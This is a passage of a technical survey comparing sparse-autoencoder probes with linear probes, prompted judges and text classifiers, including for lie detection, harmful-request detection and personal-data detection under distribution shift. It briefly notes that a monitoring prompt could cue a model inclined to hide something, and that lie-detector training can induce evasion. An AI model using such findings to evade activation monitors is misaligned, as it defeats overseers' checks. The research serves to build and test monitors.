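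On familiar data, a probe has the advantage of training on labels, from which it learns the habits of the people who made the dataset. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two open models grade news summaries from 1 to 5. They trained probes on the models' activations using 1,280 expert ratings and tested them on 320 more. They measured agreement with the experts on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance and negative values mean systematic disagreement. On fluency, Gemma 3's own grades scored −0.42 and a probe on its activations scored 0.58.

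Some of the probe's lead over Gemma's own grades on fluency may come from the labels it was trained on, rather than from information that Gemma represented but did not use in its grades. Gemma was told to look for formatting problems, and every summary in the dataset was in lower case, so it may have marked down a flaw that the experts ignored. A probe trained on the experts' ratings can learn to ignore that flaw too. On consistency, the probe agreed with the experts less than Gemma's own grades did (0.56 against 0.64).

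*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) has a similar imbalance. It trains classifiers on activations to detect answers altered to lower a judge's score, and compares them with an untrained text detector, GPT-4o-mini. The text detector did much worse, which the paper cites as evidence that the signal is cleaner in the activations than in the text. A text classifier trained on the same labels would have been a fairer comparison. One of the activation classifiers also dropped from an AUROC of 0.926 on development data to 0.839 on other domains, a kind of loss that doesn't affect an untrained detector.

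### Keeping the comparison fair

A probe and its baselines should use the same labels, and any that learn from examples should get the same number of them. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the word-count classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe with an AUROC of 0.87 would therefore beat the classifier trained on 500 examples but not the one trained on about 5,000. Word-count classifiers start with no knowledge of language, so a small training set hurts them more than it hurts a probe, whose inputs come from a model that has already learned a great deal.

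Tuning effort is harder to equalise. A researcher may try dozens of layers, penalties and pooling rules for a probe but write only one prompt for the judge. Tillman and Mossing say they probably underestimate their judge, because they put little work into its prompt and did not let it reason before answering. Adding up to 32 labelled examples to the prompt did not help and tended to make moderation worse. *Why2Speak* (2026) chooses the probe's layer by nested cross-validation, which keeps a lucky choice of layer from inflating the probe's score relative to a judge's.

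Each method should also have access to the same text. *Why2Speak* compares its probes with a word-count classifier that reads only the prompt. The probes do only slightly better than the classifier before the model has reasoned, but far better afterwards. By then, the activations also reflect the model's written reasoning, which the classifier never receives. The comparison shows that the reasoning adds information, but testing whether activations are needed to extract it would require a classifier that also reads the reasoning.

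A test of transfer should not use labelled data from the test distribution to choose the probe's layer or threshold, because the probe would then already be adapted to that distribution. If researchers do tune the probe on such data, they should choose the judge's prompt and threshold on the same examples.

### Control tasks

A probe's score may reflect something other than the model's representation, a concern that predates work on lie detection. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they built a control task that randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels and keeps that label in every context. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising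 their labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's extra tenth of a point may therefore come from its greater ability to memorise. Ranking by selectivity can also reverse a ranking by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

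Researchers still use control tasks. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) applies the original version to SAE probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to activations from a language model's step-by-step reasoning. The second paper trains probes to predict which of these activations recover the answer when transplanted into another run. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, the paper trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for another, so they detect more than position.

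*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the original control task, which assigns random labels to words, because it is artificial, unlike natural language, and best solved by a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new probing method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Selectivity, the gap between these scores, would have ranked it as the worst probe tested, but the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly one can encode the labels given the activations, which accounts for both the final accuracy and the effort of learning the labels.

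A control task does not test for the main danger with a lie detector, which is that the probe detects the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. A linear probe that cannot memorise random labels may still do this, because the instruction correlates with the label in the training data. To detect this problem, we need to know how well the instruction alone predicts the label.

### Floors and ceilings

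Garg's method does this by placing a probe's score between two reference points. The floor is the best score reachable from a restricted set of inputs, which the researcher names in advance. The ceiling is the best score reachable from everything the model received. The share of the available information that the probe recovers is then

recovered share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

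Garg, an independent researcher and the paper's sole author, tested the method on small transformers of up to about 800,000 parameters, on a task where both reference points can be calculated exactly. Each input is a set of 32 simulated studies of the same effect. Every study reports an estimate and its sampling variance *σ*ᵢ², the uncertainty due to its limited sample. The true effect also varies from study to study, with a variance *τ*² that the transformer never receives and has to infer from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe's target is the logarithm of the total precision,

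log Σᵢ 1/(*σ*ᵢ² + *τ*²)

which depends on both variances. The floor is what the sampling variances alone predict, and the ceiling is what the variances and the estimates predict together. Garg scores predictions by *R*², the share of the target's variation that they account for.

The distribution shift makes the individual studies much noisier. The probe's *R*² falls from 0.64 to 0.40, which looks like a representation breaking down. But the ceiling falls too, because noisy estimates reveal less about *τ*²:

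| | Probe | Floor | Ceiling | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.81 = 0.78 |
| After the shift | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.31 / 0.38 = 0.82 |

The probe recovers about the same share as before, so its lower score reflects less informative data. However, the error of the transformer's own predictions grew 12- to 15-fold in all but the smallest model, to more than twice that of an ideal predictor that knows *τ*². A stable recovered share therefore does not mean that the model predicts well under the shift.

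Reporting the probe's lead over a baseline would not have settled the matter. With linear predictors throughout, adding the activations to the sampling variances raised *R*² by 0.58 before the shift and by only 0.31 after it, but the gap between floor and ceiling had shrunk in the same proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33. The probes for language learners' proficiency also lost some of their lead over their baseline on new collections, and part of that loss could in principle have the same cause.

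The method can also confirm that a probe has failed. In the two-coordinate example, the probe's AUROC dropped from 0.999 to 0.74 when the spurious cue became uninformative. Some of the drop was unavoidable, because the best possible score on the new data was 0.92. The rest occurred because the probe's direction was wrong for the new data. With guessing (0.5) as the floor, the recovered share fell from 1 to a little over one half.

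Outside simulations, a researcher must estimate both reference points, and setting either too low inflates the recovered share. For published probes on language models, Garg could not estimate most of the ceilings and set them to 1, which can only make a positive share smaller. Garg estimated the floors, including those for truth probes, with classifiers applied to the wording, and a better classifier might raise them. When the floor is close to 1, as with the users' ages, a difference of one or two points changes the share a lot, so Garg compares the raw scores instead. Garg also compares raw scores when a floor is well below chance, which happens when a cue in the wording reverses between the training data and the new data.

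## Sparse-autoencoder probes: how they work and where they lost to simpler probes

A linear probe on raw activations can put weight on any of several thousand entries, so it can pick up many weak cues that happen to correlate with the label. A probe can instead take the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as its inputs. If each latent stands for one recognisable concept, a probe that uses only a few latents may pick up fewer of these cues. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at Anthropic, MIT and Google DeepMind compared SAE probes with ordinary ones, including on unfamiliar data, and found that the SAE probes mostly did not work better.

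### How to build an SAE probe

An SAE turns an activation *h* into a list of latents *z* and then rebuilds the activation from them:

*z* = σ(*E*(*h* − *c*) + *e*)

*ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*

Here *E* and *D* are the encoder and decoder matrices, *c* and *e* are lists of constants, and σ replaces values that are too small with zero. An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. One SAE that Kantamneni and colleagues used has a width of about 131,000 and an L0 of 114, so on average fewer than one in a thousand latents is active per token.

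To build a probe, they run the labelled texts through the language model and encode the last token's activation. For each latent *i*, they then compute how far its average differs between the classes:

*d*ᵢ = |average of *z*ᵢ over positives − average of *z*ᵢ over negatives|

They keep the *k* latents with the largest *d*ᵢ, using *k* = 16 for a probe that is easier to interpret and *k* = 128 for a more accurate one. They then fit a logistic regression on these latents with an L1 penalty, λ Σ|*w*ᵢ|, instead of the L2 penalty used for ordinary probes. The L1 penalty shrinks small weights as strongly as large ones, so it pushes the weights of weak inputs to exactly zero, while the L2 penalty has little effect on weights that are already small.

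As long as the same latents stay active, an SAE probe is a linear probe whose direction must be a combination of the *k* selected rows of *E*. This is because each active latent is a dot product of the activation with one row of *E*, plus a constant, and the probe takes a weighted sum of these latents. An ordinary linear probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, has about 3,500 free weights, compared with 16 or 128 for the SAE probe.

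### Why fewer inputs might help

A variant of the earlier two-coordinate lie detector shows when this restriction would help. The true signal of lying stays the same, but a hundred faint cues replace the single strong one. Each averages +0.2 in lies and −0.2 in honest replies, with the same independent noise as before. A probe on all 101 inputs matches the earlier probe (1, 2), with an AUROC of 0.999 on the training distribution and 0.74 once the cues stop being informative. A probe that uses only the input with the largest difference in means selects the true signal, whose difference is 2, compared with 0.4 for each cue. Its AUROC is 0.92 in both cases, so it does worse than the full probe on the training distribution but better after the shift.

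With a single strong cue, the same rule hurts performance under shift. The cue's difference in means is 4 and the signal's is 2, so a one-input probe uses only the cue. Its AUROC is 0.998 on the training distribution but 0.5 when the cue becomes uninformative, compared with 0.74 for the ordinary probe. The selection step uses the training labels, so it favours whatever separates the training classes. It also helps only if the SAE has a latent for the signal.

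A strong cue might still be easier to deal with in an SAE probe, because latents have descriptions. Someone who sees that a lie detector relies on a latent for question marks, for example, can remove that latent.

### An early report in favour

In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported encouraging experiments at Anthropic in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary findings that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

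The probes were trained to distinguish harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. The training prompts were synthetic, and the test sets were several other synthetic datasets and one written by people. The SAE probes used an L1 penalty and the raw-activation probes an L2 penalty. Both types were tried with the last token alone and with max-pooling, which takes the highest value each probe input reaches anywhere in the prompt.

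With max-pooling, the SAE probes did about as well as the raw-activation probes on the synthetic datasets, or slightly better, but raw activations from the last token did better on the human-written prompts. Bricken and colleagues saw much the same pattern in a small 18-layer model and in Claude 3 Sonnet, where their SAE had a million latents.

The result most relevant to distribution shift came from a synthetic dataset translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew and into base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. The SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation probe 0.90, a wider gap than on the untranslated prompts. The argument for SAE probes implies this kind of advantage. But this was one dataset, and the SAE was trained mainly on biology text, so it may have had unusually good latents for this task. The SAE probes were behind on the human-written prompts,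 which were also a shift from the synthetic training data.

One latent that counted heavily towards "harmless" in the SAE probe fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. In the synthetic data, prompts with such instructions were mostly harmless. When Bricken and colleagues added similar text to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE probe and the raw-activation probe classified almost all of them as harmless. Both probes had therefore learned to treat such formatting instructions as a sign of harmlessness. The SAE provided a readable description of this cue, which let the researchers find the shared weakness.

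### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

The next project also began with favourable results. Kantamneni and Engels first posted about a two-week experiment on more than 60 datasets. SAE probes beat the best of five baselines in 27% of combinations of dataset and training size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. They have since added a note at the top of the post saying that their results are now "substantially more negative".

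The paper that followed uses 113 two-class datasets. Some tasks need only a word or a fact, such as identifying whether an athlete plays basketball or a place is in Manhattan. Others are harder, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or one sentence follows from another. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on up to 1,024 examples per dataset, using the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

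They compared SAE probes with five methods that take raw activations:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression after reducing each activation to its main directions of variation (PCA)
- nearest neighbours, which labels an example like the training examples closest to it
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Each of the five methods had ten possible settings. All of them use the model's activations, so the paper compares probes only with other probes and does not test whether a text classifier would have done as well.

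With so many methods and datasets, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some dataset by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore measured how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes available. For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes included. The gain is the difference between the two test scores.

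SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding them as an option slightly lowered the average test score. This can happen when an SAE probe does well on the validation data by chance and displaces a baseline that would have done better on the test data. Adding several SAE probes at once makes this more likely, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge. But they also compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline directly, without this selection step, and the baselines still scored higher on average.

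The selection rule also explains part of the change from their earlier findings. In a later account of the project, Subhash and Josh recall that SAE probes seemed to win on noisy datasets when they picked the candidate with the highest test score. When they chose using validation data instead, they could not reliably tell which method would do better, so they concluded that the wins were probably due to chance.

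SAE probes have the least to offer when data is plentiful and balanced, because an ordinary probe can then learn a good direction. The paper therefore also varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positives from 5% to 95%, and the share of wrong training labels from 0 to 50%. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement at any of these values. With very few examples, the selection procedure often picked an SAE probe, but only because many methods had perfect validation scores and ties went to SAEs. The results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B with a different family of SAEs, although SAE probes did better on a few datasets there.

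To check whether better SAEs would change the outcome, Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Probes built on newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Eight shifted datasets

Validation data does not show which method to choose under distribution shift, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared one SAE probe with one logistic regression on raw activations. They trained both on the original data for eight tasks and tested them on 300 shifted examples per task.

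Six of the shifts are the altered names, cartoon characters and translations mentioned earlier. The three translated tasks are to detect whether an English phrase such as "living room" occurs in a text. The other two shifts use existing, harder versions of a grammar test and a logical entailment test.

Logistic regression generalised better overall, but the SAE probes may have lost mainly on the translated tasks. In the earlier version of this experiment, with a different SAE and 100 latents, Subhash and Josh found that most differences were within the margin of error but that SAE probes did far worse after translation. The later experiment also covered only eight tasks, and Kantamneni and colleagues did not repeat the shift test on Llama. It therefore gives good evidence against an SAE advantage under shift, but weaker evidence that SAE probes do worse under shifts other than translation.

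On the "living room" task, one latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 by itself on the English test data but 0.64 on the French translation. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages and measured the latent on each. It was most active on the English phrase and inactive on the French one. A latent for "control group" likewise scored perfectly in English but did not fire on the Spanish, German or French translations. Subhash and Josh attribute this to the SAEs' training data, which was mostly English.

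This failure differs from the lie-detector example, which involved spurious cues. In English, a latent that fires on "living room" detects exactly what the task requires, but it is too narrow for the new data. A probe trained on raw activations is not tied to such a latent, and the direction it learns may include something the English and French phrases share.

Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the SAE probe did better on their translated dataset. Their task was to recognise a broad kind of harmful request rather than a particular phrase, they pooled over all tokens, and their SAE had been trained on far more text about the relevant subject. Any of these differences could have affected the result, but neither experiment isolates their effects.

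### Removing latents judged irrelevant

Spurious cues could still have contributed to the losses. To test this, Kantamneni and colleagues took three tasks on which SAE probes had done badly under shift. For each one, they selected eight latents, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe them, and asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. They then removed latents from the bottom of the ranking and refitted the probe. Four of the eight latents for "living room" show what the ranking had to work with:

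| Description of the latent | Relevance rank | AUROC in English | AUROC in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor settings and times of day | 2 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Technical terms from computing and engineering | 7 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Objects used in scientific experiments | 8 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The latent for technical terms looks like a spurious cue, since it separated the classes well in English but did no better than guessing in French. The latent for scientific experiments is more puzzling, because the model ranked it last, yet in French it did as well as the latent for living rooms. (With 300 examples, an AUROC of 0.65 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the 0.01 difference between them is well within sampling error.) Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the latent's description may be poor or that the French test set may contain a cue of its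 own.

Pruning from eight latents to the single most relevant one raised the AUROC under shift by 0.024 on "living room" and by 0.052 on the entailment task, but did not help on the third task, recognising politicians. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so most of the loss came from latents that did not generalise to the new data, even when their descriptions fitted the task.

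The descriptions were more useful for checking datasets. In a set of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent separated the two classes with an AUROC of about 0.82 but fired mostly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. An ordinary probe could reveal this as well. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression over 2.8 million tokens of general text, it gave its highest scores to punctuation. Subhash and Josh still found the SAE more convenient, and they doubt that this check would work for a cue that is only the second or third most important one a probe has learned.

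### The effect of pooling

Bricken and colleagues pooled over all tokens, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in their main experiments. This difference could have explained why SAE probes did better in Bricken and colleagues' study. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this explanation on 60 randomly selected datasets.

Max-pooling suits latents because each latent is zero on most tokens, so its maximum shows whether its concept appeared anywhere in the text, even hundreds of tokens before the end. A single entry of a raw activation usually doesn't correspond to a concept, so its maximum over a long text is not very informative. Max-pooling raw activations entry by entry, as Bricken and colleagues did, therefore gives a weak baseline.

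SAE probes beat the baseline on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. Their share rose to 19.6% when they could use max-pooling and the baseline was still limited to the last token. This gain can't be credited to the latents alone, because max-pooling gave the SAE probes access to the whole text. Kantamneni and colleagues then added an attention probe, which also draws on every token, to the baseline, and used validation data to choose between the pooled and last-token versions of each method. The SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

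More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from comparing a method that used every token with one that used a single token. The remaining share is still about four times the original 2.2%, but the counts are small, since the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that attention-based pooling might improve both kinds of probe but had not tried it. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) accepts that the choice of baseline mattered here but warns against attributing every favourable SAE result to pooling, since the studies also differ in their classifiers and in how they select latents.

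### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the most direct test of whether SAE probes hold up better than simpler probes under distribution shift. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task because they expected SAE probes to do better on it, since these probes are less able to fit subtle cues in the training data.

The probes had to classify whether the user of a chat version of Gemma 2 9B wanted help with something harmful, regardless of whether the model would refuse. Smith and colleagues used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources, and 3,850 test examples from other collections of prompts. They altered some prompts to disguise a harmful request or to embed harmful-looking text in a harmless task, so that alarming words alone were not enough to determine the label. The test set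 used styles of alteration that did not occur in training.

The linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit even the training set. An SAE probe with about 20 latents fitted the training data and was nearly perfect on the validation data, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. This contradicted the prediction that the linear probe would lose more under shift.

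Google's SAEs were trained mostly on ordinary text, so they might have lacked latents for concepts specific to conversations. Smith and colleagues retrained some SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned others. Both helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

Another experiment separated the effect of using few latents from the effect of the SAE itself. Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activation *ĥ*, which has as many entries as the original and can draw on any number of latents. On familiar test data, it scored only 0.0018 lower than the probe on the original activations. On the new data, it scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned SAE. Rebuilding the activation had removed information that mattered under the shift but made almost no difference on familiar prompts, so a test on familiar data alone would have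 largely missed the loss.

Several explanations fit these results. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. The SAE may also miss some relevant directions or represent them only roughly. It may also have latents for spurious cues that are just as clear as its latents for the real signal, so the selection step would not favor the signal. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these.

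Two features of the test favoured the ordinary probe. First, its score was so close to 1 that an SAE probe could at best have tied with it. Second, the SAE had helped to clean the data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the most useful SAE latents responded to question marks, which separated the classes because only the harmless training prompts included questions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. An ordinary probe trained on the original data would presumably have learned these cues and generalised less well. The test also included no text classifier, so the score of 0.999 does not show that the task required activations.

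After these results, the team decided to deprioritise basic research on SAEs. Smith and colleagues write that the probing experiment alone would not have been enough to justify this decision. They also cite Kantamneni and colleagues' work and other groups' disappointing results when using SAEs to remove knowledge from models and steer their behaviour. They judged that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them, but they still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour and debugging datasets. The experiment also left them more optimistic about ordinary linear probes, which they now expected could monitor models for unsafe behaviour with little compute.

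### Later comparisons

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports a similar gap on in-distribution data. It compares two lie detectors trained on 3,250 labelled examples and tested on the same random split. The detector using raw activations had an AUROC of 0.993, and the one using SAE latents had an AUROC of 0.903. Raw activations also did much better with 300 training examples, where the SAE's preselected set of meaningful inputs should have helped most.

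Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 16,384 known directions in a 768-dimensional space. This design rules out one possible explanation for the SAEs' errors, that language models do not represent all concepts as directions an SAE could recover. They scored the detection of each feature with F1, which is high only when most alarms are correct and most positives are caught. Logistic regression on the activations averaged 0.974, while the latents of the best SAE averaged about 0.88. The latents were learned without labels and each was used alone, so the comparison is harder on them than a test of SAE probes would be. Still, the SAEs fell short even though every concept was a direction, which points to a weakness in the SAEs themselves.

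It is also unclear how much training the SAE improves a probe. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when probes used five latents, SAEs with part of the network frozen at random values came within 3–8% of fully trained ones. Much of a sparse probe's performance may therefore come from using labelled data to select latents. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) argues that linear probes on raw activations also fail under one kind of shift, when known concepts occur in new combinations.

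Results were less uniform in a larger test under distribution shift. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts on 16 of 17 datasets and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC over all the left-out examples was 0.912 for raw activations and 0.838 for SAE latents. The SAE came from an earlier layer than the raw activations, but this does not explain the gap, because raw activations from that layer did about as well as those from the later one.

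However, one dataset accounts for about 5 of the 7 percentage points between the two probes' average accuracies. On its 15,000 prompts, most of which had malicious instructions hidden in other material, the SAE probe was right 26% of the time and the raw-activation probe 63%. The SAE probe was more accurate on 9 of the other 16 datasets, often by a small margin, and on Gemma-3-27B it was ahead overall.

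## Where sparse-autoencoder probes did better, and the explanations offered

SAE probes have also outperformed ordinary probes in some comparisons, and Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses them to find personal data in messages to its AI agents. But the ordinary probes often had access to less of the text, which makes those comparisons weaker evidence for SAE probes.

### One latent for unanswerable questions

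In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested whether a single latent in Gemma 2 could track a broad concept, in this case whether a question can be answered. They trained on 2,000 questions about short passages from SQuAD, a standard reading test. They tested on four other collections: similar questions from another source, yes/no questions, equations, and questions about the ages of real and made-up celebrities. An equation problem is unanswerable if, for example, it gives only n = 17 and u = 38 and asks for n × t.

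Each SAE probe used one of about 131,000 latents and had only two fitted parameters, a slope and an intercept. In the main experiments, Heindrich and colleagues used the latent's value before the SAE sets small values to zero. The SAE probe was therefore a linear probe limited to the SAE's fixed set of directions, whereas an ordinary linear probe could use any direction.

On held-out SQuAD questions, the best latents were about 80% accurate and the ordinary probe about 90%. Neither was reliable on other datasets. At the deeper of the two layers tested, the ordinary probe and several latents did well on equations, and a few latents matched the ordinary probe on the similar questions. Some latents did well on celebrities, where the ordinary probe did badly, but the latents did badly on the yes/no questions. The ordinary probe's results on those other datasets also varied considerably when Heindrich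 and colleagues retrained it on different random samples of SQuAD.

Picking the latent that happened to work on the celebrity questions requires labels for those questions, which someone training only on SQuAD would not have. When Heindrich and colleagues searched with each collection's own labels, they found a latent with more than 80% accuracy for every collection. The SAE therefore contained useful latents, but searching with SQuAD labels often missed them. Combining up to five latents raised accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other collections. The study has no text-based baseline, although a judge could presumably notice that t has not been given a value.

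### Asking the model before probing it

Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, compared SAE probes with probes they had trained on the judge's own prompt, a method they call prompted probing. An ordinary probe uses activations that the model computed while writing or answering. Prompted probing first copies the conversation into a new prompt as plain text, adds the monitoring question and runs the model up to the point where it would answer. The probe then uses the last token's activation from a layer about three quarters of the way through the model.

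The question is meant to make the model gather relevant information at the last token, but this requires a second pass over the conversation. If the question comes only after the conversation, one pass over the conversation serves every category of content, whereas also putting the question before it requires a separate pass for each category. For a 1,000-token conversation, ten categories and a 40-token question, using only the later question takes about 1,400 tokens instead of more than 10,000. Tillman and Mossing left out the earlier question because doing so reduced accuracy only slightly.

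Their SAE probe needs no second pass. It max-pools the latents and fits a logistic regression on the 1,000 that best separate the classes. Most of the compute went into training the SAE, which has about 512,000 latents, on 136 billion tokens of general text and then 7.7 billion tokens of chat.

Prompted probing did best overall when a second pass was available and labels were few, and simply asking the model was a strong alternative. With many labels, SAE probes did about as well as prompted probes. Without a second pass, SAE probes beat ordinary probes at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, but did worse on the sentiment of film reviews when labels were scarce. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the last token holds most of the sentiment and that the other tokens add noise. An SAE probe restricted to the last token did better on the reviews, which supports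 this explanation.

Tillman and Mossing's ordinary probe used only the last token in every task. They tried two other ways of pooling raw activations, which made it worse, but they did not try an attention probe. In the 113-dataset study, adding an attention probe to the baselines removed more than half of the SAE probes' apparent wins. Some of the SAE probes' advantage in Tillman and Mossing's tests may also come from access to the whole conversation. Combining SAE latents with prompting gave little extra benefit, which fits this explanation because both collect evidence from earlier tokens.

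The SAE probes' advantage was also unreliable on new data. Tillman and Mossing compared how well probes with equal in-distribution AUROCs transferred. In two of four cases, SAE probes transferred worse than ordinary probes, most clearly from English to other languages. Prompted probes did as well as ordinary ones or better in all four, but the monitoring question they add to the prompt could cue a model inclined to hide something to do so.

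### Toxic text in several languages

The "living room" latent in the 113-dataset study failed on translated text, but a latent for a broader concept might still work. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, tested this on toxic comments in five languages, using SAEs for Gemma 2. They summed each latent's values over all tokens, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and used these binary values as inputs to a logistic regression.

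When the training and test comments were in the same language, the SAE probes had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for probes on raw activations. SAE probes trained on English comments and tested on Spanish, Russian or German ones scored 15–20% lower than probes trained in the test language. Translating the test comments into English did not help.

Across all language pairs, SAE probes had the highest individual scores, but their scores also varied the most, with an especially poor result from German to Chinese. Raw-activation probes were more consistent. SAE probes using 10 to 50 selected latents scored higher on average than those using every latent. The best score over many pairs is of limited use to a developer who has to choose a method before seeing labels in the new language.

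Gallifant and colleagues' raw-activation baseline has the same weakness as Tillman and Mossing's, because it used only the last token while the SAE probe used every token. Gallifant and colleagues also included a word-count classifier, which their SAE probes beat on average over a wider set of tasks. They left out fine-tuned text classifiers, which they considered harder to interpret.

They also trained SAE probes to predict whether the 9-billion-parameter chat model would answer a question correctly. Probes trained on the 2-billion-parameter model's latents did nearly as well as those trained on the larger model's own, and sometimes better. The probes may therefore be detecting that a question is hard, or that the supplied context is unhelpful, rather than anything particular to the larger model.

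*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, used an even simpler detector on a larger selection from the same collection of comments. The detector flags a comment if any of up to ten chosen latents fires on any token. In English, its F1 was above 0.90 at the best layer. The latents chosen in English also worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic, and they transferred better in the larger of two models. This suggests that some toxicity latents respond to more than English vocabulary. The experiment has no raw-activation probe for comparison, so it does not show whether the SAE helped.

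### Personal data in messages to Rakuten

The most favourable result under a realistic shift comes from the Rakuten detector. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from messages to its AI agents before processing them further, and worked with Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. Nguyen and colleagues, from the two companies, describe the work in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025).

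The detector was trained entirely on messages written by a language model, to protect users' privacy. It was then tested on real messages in English and Japanese, which varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data.

The probes used the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a separate model from the one that answers Rakuten's users. Llama processed the same messages, and the probes classified each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these. Llama and the probes together are therefore a text classifier, and their accuracy cannot come from access to the internal state of the model that answers users.

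Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on English and Japanese web text and compared several detectors:

- an SAE probe with a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote
- a raw-activation probe with XGBoost, which adds up many small trees
- a raw-activation probe with a random forest, for a closer comparison
- attention probes on raw activations and on latents
- DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, fine-tuned on the same task

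Goodfire chose the best classifier head it had tried for each input, so the main SAE and raw-activation probes had different heads. Recall was the most important measure because missing an address was worse than raising a false alarm. An exact match required the detector to mark exactly the tokens in an item, while a partial match required at least half of them.

The SAE probe lost considerably less recall than the raw-activation probes between synthetic and real messages. The attention probes came closer to the SAE probe but still did worse on the real messages, even after extensive tuning. The fine-tuned DeBERTa matched the SAE probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones. Goodfire's case for the probe is that one can add more detectors to the same 8-billion-parameter model at almost no running cost, whereas a fine-tuned classifier needs more training for each new task.

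Goodfire also prompted Llama 3.1 8B to find the personal data itself. As a judge, it had an F1 of 51%, compared with 96% for the SAE probe on the same model. The probe had learned from labelled examples what counted as personal data and where each item began and ended, while the judge was an off-the-shelf model working from a prompt. The 45-point gap therefore includes the benefit of the labels as well as any information the prompt failed to elicit. Stronger judges did about as well as the probe, but GPT-5 Mini cost roughly 10 times as much and Claude Opus 4.1 roughly 500 times as much. Since stronger models could find the personal data from the text alone, lower cost is a clearer argument for the probe than accuracy.

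Goodfire had a commercial interest in the outcome. On its website, it presents the detector to customers as work done with Ember, its interpretability platform. But it also published the comparison in which its probe lost to DeBERTa. The notes to a February 2026 interview with its staff on the Latent Space podcast also list personal data among the tasks on which SAE latents sometimes do worse than raw activations.

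### Why the Rakuten result was different

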